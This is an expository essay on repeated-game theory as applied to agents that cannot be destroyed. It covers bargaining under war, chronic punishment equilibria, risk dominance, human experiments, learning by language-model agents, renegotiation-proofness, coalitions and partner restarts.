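Suppose the fighting leaves both sides with nothing and they have agreed, in effect, to settle on 5–5 after τ rounds. At the start each side expects an average of 5δ^τ. It can get 3.05 at once by conceding, so the war can continue only if

5 × 0.95^τ ≥ 3.05.

The longest war that satisfies this condition lasts nine rounds, with an average payoff of 3.15, compared with 2.99 for ten rounds. A side could also refuse to fight for one round before accepting its bad deal. Even if that round brought the full peace payoff of 5, the deviation would average 3.149, just below the 3.151 from nine rounds of war followed by 5–5. A nine-round war is therefore an equilibrium, and it leaves each side with 37 per cent less than an immediate 5–5 settlement would have given.

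A less equal settlement shortens the war. If A will get only 4 at the end, it will endure at most five rounds of total destruction before it prefers to concede.

If one side can secure more while the other attacks, the worst deal it must accept is better, and it will tolerate less fighting to avoid that deal. The next table repeats the calculation for different minmax payoffs, with everything else the same.

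| Minmax payoff of each side | Lowest share a side may have to accept | Most rounds of total destruction before a 5–5 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56 | 13 |
| 1 | 3.05 | 9 |
| 3 | 4.03 | 4 |
| 4 | 4.51 | 1 |

This is the same result as in the thermostat game, but with bargaining. Slantchev also distinguishes a state's ability to bear costs from its ability to impose them. If B alone became more vulnerable, so that its minmax payoff fell from 1 to 0, A's lowest share would stay at 3.05 but its highest would rise from 6.95 to 7.44.

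Making offers more often doesn't remove the problem. Shorter rounds let the sides settle sooner, but they also reduce the loss from each round of fighting. At δ = 0.99 the war can last about 50 rounds, and each side can still lose up to about 40 per cent of the value of an immediate 5–5 settlement.

So total war has to end in this example, but milder conflict can go on forever. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995), which introduced the model Slantchev built on, proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each more than its worst equilibrium. Some of these involve no agreement. With the numbers above, the two sides could fight one round in every three forever, with peace in between. At the start of each fighting round, when its prospects are worst, a side would expect an average of about 3.25, which is more than it could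 get by deviating. This is chronic punishment in the full sense, because the harm recurs without end even though neither side has broken a rule and a better agreement is available in every round.

### What a binding settlement changes

Total war is limited because the agents can make a permanent deal. In an ordinary repeated game with the same conflict payoffs but no binding agreements, the folk theorem allows average payoffs close to the minmax payoff of 1. Agents that are patient enough could fight in three rounds out of four forever and average about 1.25 each.

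Busch and Wen explain why bargaining narrows the range. Accepting an offer ends the game, so nobody can punish a player for accepting, and a player will always take an offer at least as good as refusing. Because agreement may come early, there is also no time for a long series of rewards to players who harmed themselves to punish someone, so any compensation has to come in the very next offer.

In some games this removes the bad equilibria altogether. Busch and Wen compare two negotiations over a surplus of 1 in which the players play a prisoner's dilemma after every refusal. In both, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.4 and mutual defection gives 0. They differ in what happens when one player exploits the other:

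- With 0.6 for the exploiter and −0.2 for the victim, patient players have many equilibria, including some with costly delay.
- With 0.9 for the exploiter and −1.1 for the victim, the only equilibrium outcome is immediate agreement.

To push player 1 into a bad deal, the strategies must make refusing attractive to player 2. Here they do so by having player 1 let itself be exploited after player 2 refuses. Player 2 must then make up for what player 1 lost by not defecting. In the milder game, player 2 gets 0.6 and must give back about 0.2, so it still benefits. In the harsher game, it gets 0.9 but must give back 1.1, so the greater harm makes the threat unworkable by leaving player 2 with no reason to take part.

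That escape is not available under Slantchev's assumptions. In the equilibrium that is bad for A, refusal is attractive to B because a round of peace follows it, and nobody needs compensation for keeping the peace. A comfortable peace therefore helps make the war possible, since one side can wait without losing anything while the other loses something with every refusal.

Busch and Wen also found that players must agree sooner when an agreement is worth more relative to what they get without one. Agents that would gain a lot from a joint project therefore could not keep fighting for as long as agents that are only dividing what they already have. Both results assume that accepted agreements are binding. AI agents that could not make binding agreements would be playing the ordinary repeated game, where their payoffs can be pushed lower.

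Houba and Wen (2006), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model with Different Time Preferences*, showed that Slantchev's formula for the floor can overstate the less patient side's worst equilibrium payoff. In their example, the two sides divide a surplus of 1, and the discount factor is 0.8 for the less patient side and, say, 0.99 for the other. The formula puts the less patient side's lowest payoff at about 0.28, but it gets only about 0.20 in one equilibrium. The formula holds when both sides are equally patient, as in the worked example.

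The error slightly understated the pessimistic case, since a worse deal is a stronger threat. Unequal patience can also make a delayed agreement efficient, as *Extreme equilibria in the negotiation model with different time preferences* (Houba and Wen, 2011) points out. The impatient player can enjoy the peaceful status quo for a while and leave the patient one a larger share later. This delay involves no fighting, so its efficiency does not justify a war.

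### Losing the power to hurt

Slantchev concludes that states often stop fighting because they can no longer hurt the enemy, whether or not they have been conquered. France held Verdun in 1916 despite about 400,000 casualties. In 1940 it gave up Paris after about 90,000 deaths, because the German attack had wrecked the French command and France could therefore no longer inflict serious losses.

Japan in 1945 had little hope of winning, but its military leaders wanted to do so much damage to an invading force that the Allies would offer better terms. Japan surrendered with more than two million men still under arms. Slantchev attributes the surrender in large part to the Soviet attack in Manchuria, where a supposedly elite Japanese army collapsed so quickly that the remaining hardliners concluded they could not do enough damage. In Vietnam, both sides expected worse terms if they stopped early,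 and North Vietnam could still cause American casualties until the United States withdrew.

Slantchev uses the cases to illustrate the mechanism and does not claim that it fully explains them. The Japanese leaders, for example, were mistaken about what their army could do, whereas the states in the model make no mistakes. The model also assumes that each side's ability to hurt the other stays the same, so it cannot represent the moment when one side loses that ability.

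The historical argument is discouraging for indestructible agents, because they never permanently lose the power to hurt each other. A temporary loss of power might still end a fight if the weakened agent accepted a binding settlement before it recovered. Without a settlement, the recovered agent could resume the war, and the way France and Japan left their wars would not work.

In Slantchev's model, war can occur in equilibrium even though nobody gains anything from fighting. Removing the profit from war is therefore not enough to rule it out. This limits the hopeful view's best argument, which is that the same durability makes conquest pointless because a rival always returns.

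### Whether harsher threats do only harm

Taylor's dialogue concludes from the thermostat game that, in general, giving players a way to punish one another lowers their minmax payoffs, which makes more bad equilibria possible but no more good ones. This is plainly true in the thermostat game, where everyone already wants to set 30 and threats can't improve the outcome. It is also true in the prisoner's dilemma if players are infinitely patient, as the dialogue assumes, because they can already sustain mutual cooperation without a new way to punish.

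It fails for players who discount the future. In the standard game, suppose that after a defection both players move to a continuation with an average payoff of p. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δp,

which means δ ≥ 2/(5 − p). With permanent mutual defection p is 1, and the threshold is the familiar 0.5. No equilibrium of the standard game can punish more severely than that, so steady cooperation is impossible below it. If p were −5, a δ of 0.2 would be enough.

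The threat works only if the continuation worth −5 is itself an equilibrium. Adding a third action, attack, to the standard game makes this possible. If both players attack, each gets −7. If only one attacks, the attacker gets −1 and the other player gets −5, so neither is tempted to attack for profit.

After any deviation, both players attack for one round and then return to cooperation. If either fails to attack, they attack in the next round instead. At δ = 0.2 this continuation is worth

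0.8 × (−7) + 0.2 × 3 = −5.

A player gains 2 by defecting from cooperation or by shirking its part in the attack. Either way, it then gets −7 instead of 3 in the next round. When δ is 0.2, that loss of 10 is discounted to exactly 2, which cancels the gain. Neither deviation leaves the player better off, so two very impatient players can cooperate in every round.

The players are willing to attack only because cooperation follows, and they cooperate only because an attack would follow defection. *A note on Abreu (1986)* quotes Abreu making a similar point about colluding firms, that working out the best stick-and-carrot punishment also determines how much collusion it can support.

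But the same new action lowers the minmax payoff from 1 to −5. Patient players could now attack in every other round and defect in the rest, averaging about −3 each, and punish any attempt to stop. In the original game, neither could have ended up below 1. Boyd and Richerson (1992) described this double effect in the title of a paper on social evolution, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

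In this example, whether the extra weapon is worth having depends on how patient the players are. When δ is between 0.2 and 0.5, steady cooperation is possible only with the weapon. Above 0.5, two players who observe each other perfectly could already cooperate by threatening to defect. At a δ of 0.9, the weapon would add nothing to what they get from cooperation, but it would lower the worst average payoff either could receive in equilibrium by almost 6 a round.

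## The case that the theorem predicts neither outcome

The hopeful and pessimistic arguments can both be right about the same game. When the standard game includes the attack action, for instance, patient players can sustain either steady cooperation or endless attacks. On the sceptical view, the folk theorem shows only that both outcomes are possible. The agents' behaviour depends on what they expect of one another, what has happened before and how they learn.

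### Too many equilibria

Seven years after their 1986 proof, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin called the theory of repeated games "somewhat disappointing" because it does not make sharp predictions. The economist Jean Tirole described the number of equilibria as "an embarrassment of riches". Dal Bó and Fréchette quote both remarks in their survey of experiments. Game Theory 101's *Repeated Games and the Prediction Problem*, a lecture summary, points out that any finite run of outcomes can occur in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma if the players are patient enough.

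The lecture's example is a player who lets itself be exploited for a long time. Suppose A cooperates and B defects for the first n rounds of the standard game, and both cooperate forever after that. If A refuses at any point, both defect from then on. At the start, A expects an average of 3δⁿ from going along and 1 from refusing. A will therefore accept ten rounds of exploitation at a δ of 0.9, and 109 at 0.99. An observer who saw only those rounds could not rule out that both players were in equilibrium.

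The theory does exclude some outcomes, such as average payoffs below the minmax level. But it excludes the fewest outcomes when the players are most patient, and both of the other views are about patient agents.

Theorists who want a definite prediction have to add an assumption. Tirole suggested assuming that firms settle on an equilibrium only if no other equilibrium would make all of them better off. McBride and Skaperdas predict war by excluding strategies that respond to past behaviour. Evolutionary models give conflicting results. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) cites one by Oscar Volij in which always defecting is the only strategy that survives in the long run, while the later survey cites others in which stable strategies must be cooperative under certain conditions.

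### Betting on cooperation

One way to choose among equilibria is to ask how much an agent risks by trying for the better one. In a symmetric game with two strategies, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called a strategy risk dominant if it is the best reply to an opponent equally likely to use either. A repeated game has infinitely many strategies, so theorists usually compare just two, grim trigger and always defecting.

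Suppose a player of the standard game believes that the other uses grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. Grim trigger earns 3 against itself. Against a constant defector it earns 0 once and 1 afterwards, an average of δ. Always defecting earns 5 − 4δ against grim trigger and 1 against itself. Grim trigger is therefore at least as good when

3p + δ(1 − p) ≥ (5 − 4δ)p + (1 − p),

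which, for δ above one third, simplifies to p ≥ (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

| δ | Grim trigger against a constant defector | Always defecting against grim trigger | Belief in grim trigger needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.06 |

At a δ of 0.5 cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player with any doubt that the other will cooperate does better by defecting. Cooperation becomes risk dominant at 0.6. At 0.9 a 6 per cent chance of meeting a cooperator is enough to justify cooperating, because a player that cooperates with a defector loses 1 in a single round, while one that meets a cooperator gains for as long as the game lasts. Roger Myerson showed that the beliefs that justify always defecting disappear as players become extremely patient, which suggests that evolution would lead such players to cooperate.

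This supports the hopeful view, but the result depends on how bad the payoff from being exploited is. That payoff does not affect whether grim trigger is an equilibrium. If it fell from 0 to −7, cooperation would still be an equilibrium from a δ of 0.5 upwards, but it would be risk dominant only from about 0.83. At a δ of 0.9, an agent would need to see at least a one-third chance that the other was playing grim trigger, instead of 6 per cent, before cooperating was worthwhile. Agents that can hurt each other badly therefore have more reason to hesitate before trusting first, even if they are sure to survive.

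The same reasoning can favour a bad equilibrium. In the example of the hundred prisoners with thermostats, suppose δ is 0.9 and each prisoner thinks the others will either all obey Taylor's rule or all set 30 whatever happens. Obeying when the others set 30 makes the room about 0.7 degrees hotter. Always setting 30 when the others obey makes them keep punishing, so the room is on average 0.2 degrees hotter if the normal setting is 99, and 8.3 degrees hotter if it is 90. A prisoner should therefore obey the 99-degree rule only if it is at least 78 per cent sure that the others will. For the 90-degree rule, 8 per cent is enough. The 90-degree equilibrium is easier to reach because its punishment is much worse than its normal state.

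### How people play

The economist Dal Bó tested these ideas on 390 UCLA undergraduates, who played prisoner's dilemmas anonymously through computers, never with the same partner twice. In half the sessions, a roll of a four-sided die after each round decided whether the game continued. Students were still learning in the first three games of each kind. In later games, they cooperated 9 per cent of the time when there was only one round, 27 per cent when the chance of another round was one half, and 37 per cent when it was three quarters.

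Longer games might encourage cooperation simply because they are longer, so the other sessions used games of fixed length. Students who knew they would play exactly four rounds cooperated in the first round 35 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent in the random games that lasted four rounds on average. By the fourth round the figures were 11 and 35 per cent. Small changes in payoffs also mattered. Dal Bó used two versions of the game, and when the chance of another round was one half, mutual cooperation was an equilibrium outcome in only one of them. Mutual cooperation made up 19 per cent of outcomes in that version and 3 per cent in the other.

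These results support the theory where it rules outcomes out. But where the theory allowed mutual cooperation, it occurred only a fifth of the time. How often the students cooperated also depended heavily on which games they had just played. When the chance of another round was one half, they cooperated 15 per cent of the time after single-round games and 38 per cent after the longer ones.

In their 2011 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette gave people much more practice. Each of 266 New York University undergraduates played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a randomly chosen partner for each game. Players earned 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other player earned 12. Each session used one of three payoffs for mutual cooperation and one of two probabilities of another round.

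| Chance of another round | Payoff for mutual cooperation | Belief in grim trigger needed to cooperate | Opened with cooperation, first game | Opened with cooperation, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | None is enough | 34% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

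Beginners' choices had little to do with how strong a belief cooperation required, but over all the games, cooperation rates followed the required belief closely, with only the two games that required the strongest beliefs out of order. Where cooperation was risk dominant, the share of students who opened with it rose with practice, from 47 per cent in games that began in the first ten rounds of a session to 71 per cent in games that began a hundred or so rounds later. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, the share fell from 31 to 22 per cent.

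Even where cooperation was risk dominant, it fell between the first and last games in three of the nine sessions. One reason may be that students learned from whoever they happened to meet. In the game with a payoff of 40 and a 0.75 chance of another round, a student whose last partner had opened with cooperation was 34 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation with the next one. Luck in the early pairings could therefore move a group towards cooperation or away from it. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a learning model to the choices and ran it for 1,000 games. With a payoff of 48 and a 0.5 chance of another round, simulated cooperation stayed at around 40 per cent, even though cooperation was risk dominant.

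In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 32 versions of the game from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of their seventh repeated game.

| Condition | Condition fails | Condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 14% | 49% |
| Cooperation is risk dominant | 16% | 56% |

When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games. They cooperated at high rates only when conditions strongly favoured it. In one version with very little cooperation, the payoffs were equivalent to those of the standard game with −15 for the exploited player instead of 0. Cooperation was an equilibrium there because the chance of another round was 0.75, but a player needed to be 80 per cent sure that the other would cooperate for it to be worth the risk.

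The survey's statistical estimates also give a rough forecast for the standard game. By their fifteenth repeated game, about 43 per cent of people would start by cooperating at a δ of 0.5, 64 per cent at 0.75 and 75 per cent at 0.9. So even at 0.9, where a 6 per cent belief is enough to justify cooperating, about a quarter of experienced players would start by defecting.

The evidence counts against confident versions of both rival views, but it also limits the sceptical one. Game Theory 101 treats preferring some equilibria to others as a value judgment by the modeller. The experiments make that choice partly an empirical question, because the payoffs and the chance of another round predict much of what experienced human players do.

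These experiments provide much less evidence about chronic punishment, because none of the students could have become trapped in anything worse than mutual defection. The games were also short, averaging about three rounds in the pooled data. Frechette and Yuksel found that when people expected longer interactions with the same discount factor, they defected more and used grim trigger less. Results from short games may therefore overstate cooperation in very long ones. AI agents may also begin with quite different expectations from students, so experiments on AI agents need separate treatment.

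### Whether learning picks an equilibrium

The students changed partners after every game, but two agents in one endless game could keep learning about each other until each one's expectations matched what the other did. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, always choose a best reply to those beliefs, and never rule out what happens, their play eventually approaches a Nash equilibrium.

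Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extended this result to agents built on language models, which do not reliably choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Kang assumes that such an agent picks one hypothesis about the opponent at random, in proportion to how strongly it believes each one, and then plays a best reply to that hypothesis. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the agent's expected payoff falls short of the maximum by at most the probability that two independent picks would differ. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of one hypothesis and gives the other 10 per cent loses at most 0.18. The loss falls to zero as evidence rules out hypotheses that would require different play.

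Kang's agents are "reasonably reasoning" if they update by Bayes' rule and eventually choose nearly best replies along the path play actually takes. If they also learn to predict that path, then with probability 1 their play eventually stays close to that of some approximate Nash equilibrium, but the theorem does not identify which one.

Suppose two players of the standard game, with a δ of 0.9, choose exact best replies and consider only grim trigger and always defecting. If each starts with a 5 per cent belief that the other uses grim trigger, both defect in the first round, see the other defect, and defect for ever. If each starts with 7 per cent, both cooperate, take the other's cooperation as proof of grim trigger, and keep cooperating. Both pairs predict each other perfectly from the second round on and end in equilibrium, but a difference of two percentage points in their initial beliefs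 determines whether they get 1 or 3 a round. In tests of a language model, Kang likewise counted both mutual defection and mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as reaching equilibrium.

The assumptions are also demanding. Kang assumes that each agent that picks hypotheses at random considers a finite list of strategies, and that this list includes the opponent's true strategy. All agents are assumed to observe every action. The theorem also excludes a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors, but not the prisoner's dilemma, and it sets no limit on how long convergence takes.

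The condition about the true strategy is hard to meet. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that players often cannot hold beliefs broad enough to include each other's true strategies while also playing best replies after every possible history. An agent that chooses best replies to a broad set of beliefs may use a strategy that its opponent's beliefs leave out. Kang avoids the contradiction by following a 2022 paper by Thomas Norman, which requires accurate predictions and good replies only along the path the players actually follow. Agents that meet this weaker condition may still be wrong about what would happen if one of them deviated. They could keep harming each other because each wrongly expects worse if it stops.

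### Whether agents can compute an equilibrium

An agent might try to calculate an equilibrium instead of reaching one by learning. Michael Littman and Peter Stone published an efficient method for two players in 2005. But in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2008) proved that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game with three players is intractable in general, including when every payoff is −1, 0 or 1.

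Their proof shows that a repeated game with k + 1 players is as hard to solve as a single-round game with k players. Earlier work had shown that solving single-round games is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. The result assumes that at least one problem in that class has no fast randomised algorithm. The result was surprising because the folk theorem supplies so many equilibria that finding one had seemed likely to be easy.

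Borgs and colleagues also conclude that in general games with three or more players, no efficient learning rule is always rational to adopt. For any such rule, there are games in which a player could do better by using a different rule when everyone else uses this one. This does not contradict Kang's theorem, which covers any number of players, because Kang puts no limit on how long learning takes.

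Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof but dispute what it means for real players. The proof requires that no player could gain by deviating, even with unlimited computing power. Halpern and colleagues consider only deviations that a player could compute in a reasonable time, let players remember earlier calculations, and assume that secure public-key encryption exists. Under these conditions, an algorithm can efficiently find an approximate equilibrium for any fixed number of players.

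The encryption lets players coordinate their punishment of a deviator in a way the deviator cannot predict. Several players can often hold a deviator's payoff lower if they randomise together than if they randomise separately. In the strategies that Halpern and colleagues construct, everyone follows a fixed sequence of actions until somebody deviates. The others then use their moves in the game to send one another an encrypted random number, and the deviator sees these moves but cannot decode them. The punishers feed the number into a formula that determines what each of them plays, so their actions fit together but look random to the deviator.

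Halpern and colleagues also give a subgame-perfect version, with punishments of limited length. In it, players replace their encryption keys often, so a player who could break one key would gain little from it.

The dispute hardly matters for many games, because they have an equilibrium that any number of agents can see immediately, such as always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma or setting every dial to 30 in the thermostat game. The hardness result is a reason not to assume that agents will find an equilibrium in every game, however complicated.

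A fast algorithm would not be enough by itself, because the agents must also arrive at the same equilibrium. Suppose one player of the standard game correctly calculates that grim trigger is part of an equilibrium, and the other correctly calculates that always defecting is. If each plays the strategy it found, the two are not in equilibrium. The first loses 1 in the opening round, and both defect from then on. Agents that ran the same algorithm on the same game could avoid this mismatch. In the construction by Halpern and colleagues, however, the players begin with a sequence of actions fixed in advance, so whoever chose that sequence would also have determined how well the agents fared.

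## Whether agents would keep to a punishment that harms them all

The hopeful and pessimistic views first differ on whether agents would keep up a punishment that also hurts the punishers. According to the folk theorem, they would, because each expects worse if it alone refuses. But agents might talk, act together or leave for other partners. Any of these can break a cycle of mutual harm but can also weaken the threats that support cooperation.

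### Why a punisher would punish

The simplest way to get players to carry out a punishment is to punish those who don't, but this can fail when players discount the future. In an example from Fudenberg and Maskin, the punisher loses 2 in every round that it holds an offender to a payoff of 0. It will accept that loss only to avoid a longer punishment of its own, which another player must then be willing to carry out, and so on. Each successive punishment requires a higher discount factor δ, and the required values approach 1, so no δ below 1 satisfies them all.

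The two-player proof avoids the problem by returning the players to a better path once they complete the punishment. In this example, mutual punishment gives each player −1 a round. A player that breaks off early gets 0 for one round but delays the return to the better path. Taylor's rule for the thermostat game relies on the same incentive.

In larger groups the punishers may need a separate reward. Suppose punishing an offender lowers a punisher's payoff by 4 a round for ten rounds, after which the punisher gets an extra 0.5 a round forever. At δ = 0.99, the loss is worth about 38 and the reward about 45, both valued at the start of the punishment. At δ = 0.9, the loss is worth about 26 and the reward less than 2. Only very patient agents would punish for such a reward.

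### Agreeing to call the punishment off

These incentives deal with one agent refusing on its own to carry out the punishment. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) asked what happens if the players can talk again after a deviation. Under grim trigger in the standard game, a single defection leaves both players with 1 per round, although they could get 3 by agreeing to overlook it. If they believed cooperation was possible before the defection, they have little reason to stop believing it afterwards. But a player who expects its defections to be overlooked has no reason to cooperate in the first place.

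Ray (2006), in the lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, illustrates the problem with a two-round game. In the first round, the players can get 4 each by cooperating, but either could get 5 by cheating. In the second round, they can settle on an equilibrium worth 3 each or one worth 1 each. They can cooperate in the first round by threatening to choose the worse equilibrium if anyone cheats. But if they can talk again before the second round, they will choose the better one whatever has happened, so the threat no longer works. They would do better if they could talk once and then, as Ray puts it, "turn off the conversation".

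Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no future it prescribes after one history is better for every player than a future it prescribes after another. B. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently proposed an equivalent definition. Grim trigger fails this test because it prescribes endless cooperation after some histories and endless defection after others, and both players do better under endless cooperation.

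Taylor's rule fails too, because after a deviation every prisoner would rather skip the round at 100 degrees. No other rule can both sustain the trap and pass the test. The prisoners all feel the same temperature, so if one future is better than another for one prisoner, it is better for all of them. A rule that passes the test must therefore prescribe equally good futures after every history. This rules out punishments, and without them every prisoner sets 30.

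Slantchev's wars have a similar weakness, since both states would rather skip the fighting and settle at once.

Cooperation in the standard game can survive renegotiation if the punishment benefits the punisher. After a defection, the offender cooperates for one round while the other player defects, and then both cooperate again. If the offender refuses this penance, the penance starts again.

- A player considering a defection would gain 2 now (5 instead of 3) and lose 3 in the next round (0 instead of 3). It has no reason to defect if 3δ is at least 2, so δ must be at least 2/3.
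- An offender that refuses its penance gains 1 now (1 instead of 0) and again loses 3 in the next round, so it accepts the penance if δ is at least 1/3.
- The punisher gets 5 during the penance instead of 3, so it would reject any proposal to call the punishment off.

The threshold of 2/3 is higher than grim trigger's 0.5 because one round of penance is a milder threat than endless defection. A longer penance can lower the threshold to 0.5. If a coin toss that both players see decides after each round of penance whether there will be another, an offender at δ = 0.5 expects an average payoff of 1, as under grim trigger, and cooperation is again an equilibrium.

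Joseph Farrell conjectured in 1983 that only endless defection would survive renegotiation in the prisoner's dilemma. Eric van Damme disproved this in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989). Farrell and Maskin acknowledged in a published reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), that mutual cooperation is renegotiation-proof at exactly the discount factors at which it is subgame-perfect. So in this game, the freedom to renegotiate does not make cooperation harder to sustain.

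In other games, players can sustain fewer outcomes. Farrell and Maskin show that patient players can sustain a pair of payoffs if each player can be punished without hurting the other. The punishment must hold the punished player below its payoff in that pair, even when it makes its best reply, and must give the other player at least its own payoff in the pair. Günther (2017), in *A Note on “Renegotiation in Repeated Games”*, found a faulty step in their proof, but the result stands. It implies that two firms competing on price can share the full monopoly profit only if neither gets much less than a third of it. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, the players can sustain nothing better than the single-round equilibrium.

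### Mutual harm that passes the weak test

Renegotiation does not clearly favour the hopeful view, even though cooperation in the standard game survives it and the thermostat trap does not. The weak test compares only the futures within a single equilibrium, so endless mutual defection passes because it prescribes the same future after every history. Farrell and Maskin also found that in the prisoner's dilemma every payoff the folk theorem allows can pass if the players are patient enough, including payoffs barely above mutual defection.

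Agents can keep to even worse outcomes when more harmful actions are available. Suppose the standard game again includes an attack action, with which a lone attacker loses 1 and its victim loses 5. Two agents could take turns attacking each other forever, with the victim defecting each time. Each would average about −3 per round.

The only tempting deviation is to skip an attack. If an agent defects when it is its turn to attack, both agents defect and it gets 1 instead of −1. Suppose it then forfeits its next turn, and the other agent attacks in that round too. Two rounds after the deviation, it gets −5 instead of −1. It therefore has no reason to skip an attack if 4δ² is at least 2, which requires a δ of at least about 0.71.

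This arrangement passes the weak test. Exactly one agent attacks in every round, whatever has happened before, so the two payoffs always add up to −6. Any change of schedule that helps one agent hurts the other, so the agents cannot both gain by renegotiating within the rule, even though the punishment is chronic.

Farrell and Maskin's stronger test also compares an equilibrium with other equilibria that pass the weak test. Cooperation backed by penance gives both agents 3 a round, so the alternating attacks fail the stronger test. In the prisoner's dilemma, only efficient outcomes pass it when players are patient enough.

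| Behaviour of very patient agents | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation backed by grim trigger | Fails | Fails |
| Cooperation backed by penance | Passes | Passes |
| Endless mutual defection | Passes | Fails |
| Thermostats at 99 under Taylor's rule | Fails | Fails |
| Taking turns to attack | Passes | Fails |

The strong test supports the hopeful view, but Farrell and Maskin think it may be too demanding. It can reject an equilibrium because of a better one that is not credible. In some games, including their model of price competition, no equilibrium passes the test when the players are very patient.

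### When a few agents act together

Agents may not need everyone's agreement to escape. Under Taylor's rule at 99 degrees, one prisoner who sets 30 forever ends up slightly worse off at a δ of 0.9. If two do so together, the temperature is 97.62 degrees in the first round and 98.6 in every later round, even if the other 98 follow the rule and punish them by setting 100. Both do better than at 99, at any δ. Neither gains by returning to the rule alone, because the other's refusal would trigger the punishment anyway.

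One prisoner who always sets 30 may be enough to start the collapse. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, an online post about the game, points out that the required setting is then 100 in every later round, whatever the others do. Each of them can cool the room by 0.7 degrees by also setting 30, without bringing on any worse punishment.

The post also describes a harmful rule that is more stable. The required setting rises by one degree for each prisoner who broke the rule in the previous round, up to a maximum of 100. Suppose it normally stands at 79. If one prisoner always sets 30, the others must set 80. If a second prisoner also set 30, the room would cool by 0.5 degrees at once, but the other 98 would then have to turn their dials up, which would heat it by almost 1 degree in the next round. A patient prisoner therefore does not join the first.

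The penalty runs out only when 21 prisoners have refused, after which the rest can join freely. A group that expected no one else to follow would need 31 members to make the room cooler than 79 in the long run. The rule withstands many more rebels than Taylor's, but only by making the room 20 degrees cooler. By the post's estimate, such rules can withstand up to about 30 rebels before they need larger penalties.

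A commenter on the post considered prisoners who choose with some randomness, favouring actions with higher payoffs. Enough of them might then refuse to punish at the same time by chance, and the harmful equilibrium would end. The commenter cited a result that, with less randomness, such players spend far more of their time in better equilibria but take far longer to reach one.

Chronic punishment is harder to escape when a rule can treat members of a group differently. In the example of alternating attacks, suppose the two agents consider cooperating for one round. The agent whose turn it is to attack would gain at most 6. If the rule takes away its next three turns for cooperating, it loses about 8 when δ is 0.9, so it refuses. The rule does not need to deter the victim, because a truce requires both agents.

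In *Conventions and Coalitions in Repeated Games*, Ali and Liu (2019) developed a general theory of joint deviations by groups whose members cannot commit to future behaviour. They found that, with perfect monitoring, conventions based on past play can support every feasible payoff above the minmax level, so the possibility of joint deviations rules out none of the payoffs that the folk theorem allows.

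The thermostat game is an exception, because no rule can make a prisoner who disobeys it hotter than the others. If the prisoners were already in the hottest future that a rule could threaten, they could all set 30 for one round, and nothing worse than that future could follow.

Secret payments also change the result. Ali and Liu found that if players can pay one another without being observed, every coalition can guarantee itself a certain minimum. This can shrink the possible outcomes to the core, the set of outcomes that no coalition could improve on by itself. A victim could then secretly pay its attacker to hold back, but secret payments could also break up a coalition that was enforcing cooperation. A later paper, *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026), studies how well promises and punishments deter coalitions with and without such transfers.

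### Leaving for another partner

The thought experiment assumes that the agents cannot escape one another, but if there are many of them, an agent might still be able to choose whom it deals with. An agent that can leave a partner will not accept a punishment worse than starting again with someone else. Extreme threats then stop working, including those that support cooperation.

Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, studied a large population of anonymous agents that play in pairs. Either partner can end the relationship, and a new partner knows nothing about an agent's past. If everyone used grim trigger in the standard game, an agent could earn 5 in every round by defecting, leaving, and doing the same to the next partner, so it wouldn't cooperate however patient it was. Berker and Conitzer note that AI agents such as trading bots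 might find it especially easy to hide their identities.

One solution is to start every relationship with low payoffs. All pairs follow the same planned sequence, and an agent whose partner departs from it leaves. The best sequences begin with this "hazing" period and then stay permanently at their highest payoff. No punishment could be more effective than leaving, because the partner would leave rather than accept anything worse.

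In the standard game, the two partners can defect for two rounds and then cooperate forever. An agent that defects later must repeat those two rounds with a new partner, so it loses as much as it would from a two-round punishment by a permanent partner. The threshold is therefore the same, a δ of about 0.62.

This protection lowers everyone's payoff, even if nobody ever defects. A new pair averages 1 + 2δ², or 2.62 at a δ of 0.9, instead of the 3 that partners who could not leave would get. Finding the opening that lowers payoffs least is computationally hard in general, although Berker and Conitzer give algorithms that were fast in their tests.

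In *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025) extended the model to partners with different roles and payoffs, and allowed agents to leave even when nobody had deviated. They found that in some games the total opening loss is smallest only when one partner bears more of it than the other. They also cite experiments in which most learning agents came to leave partners that defected on them.

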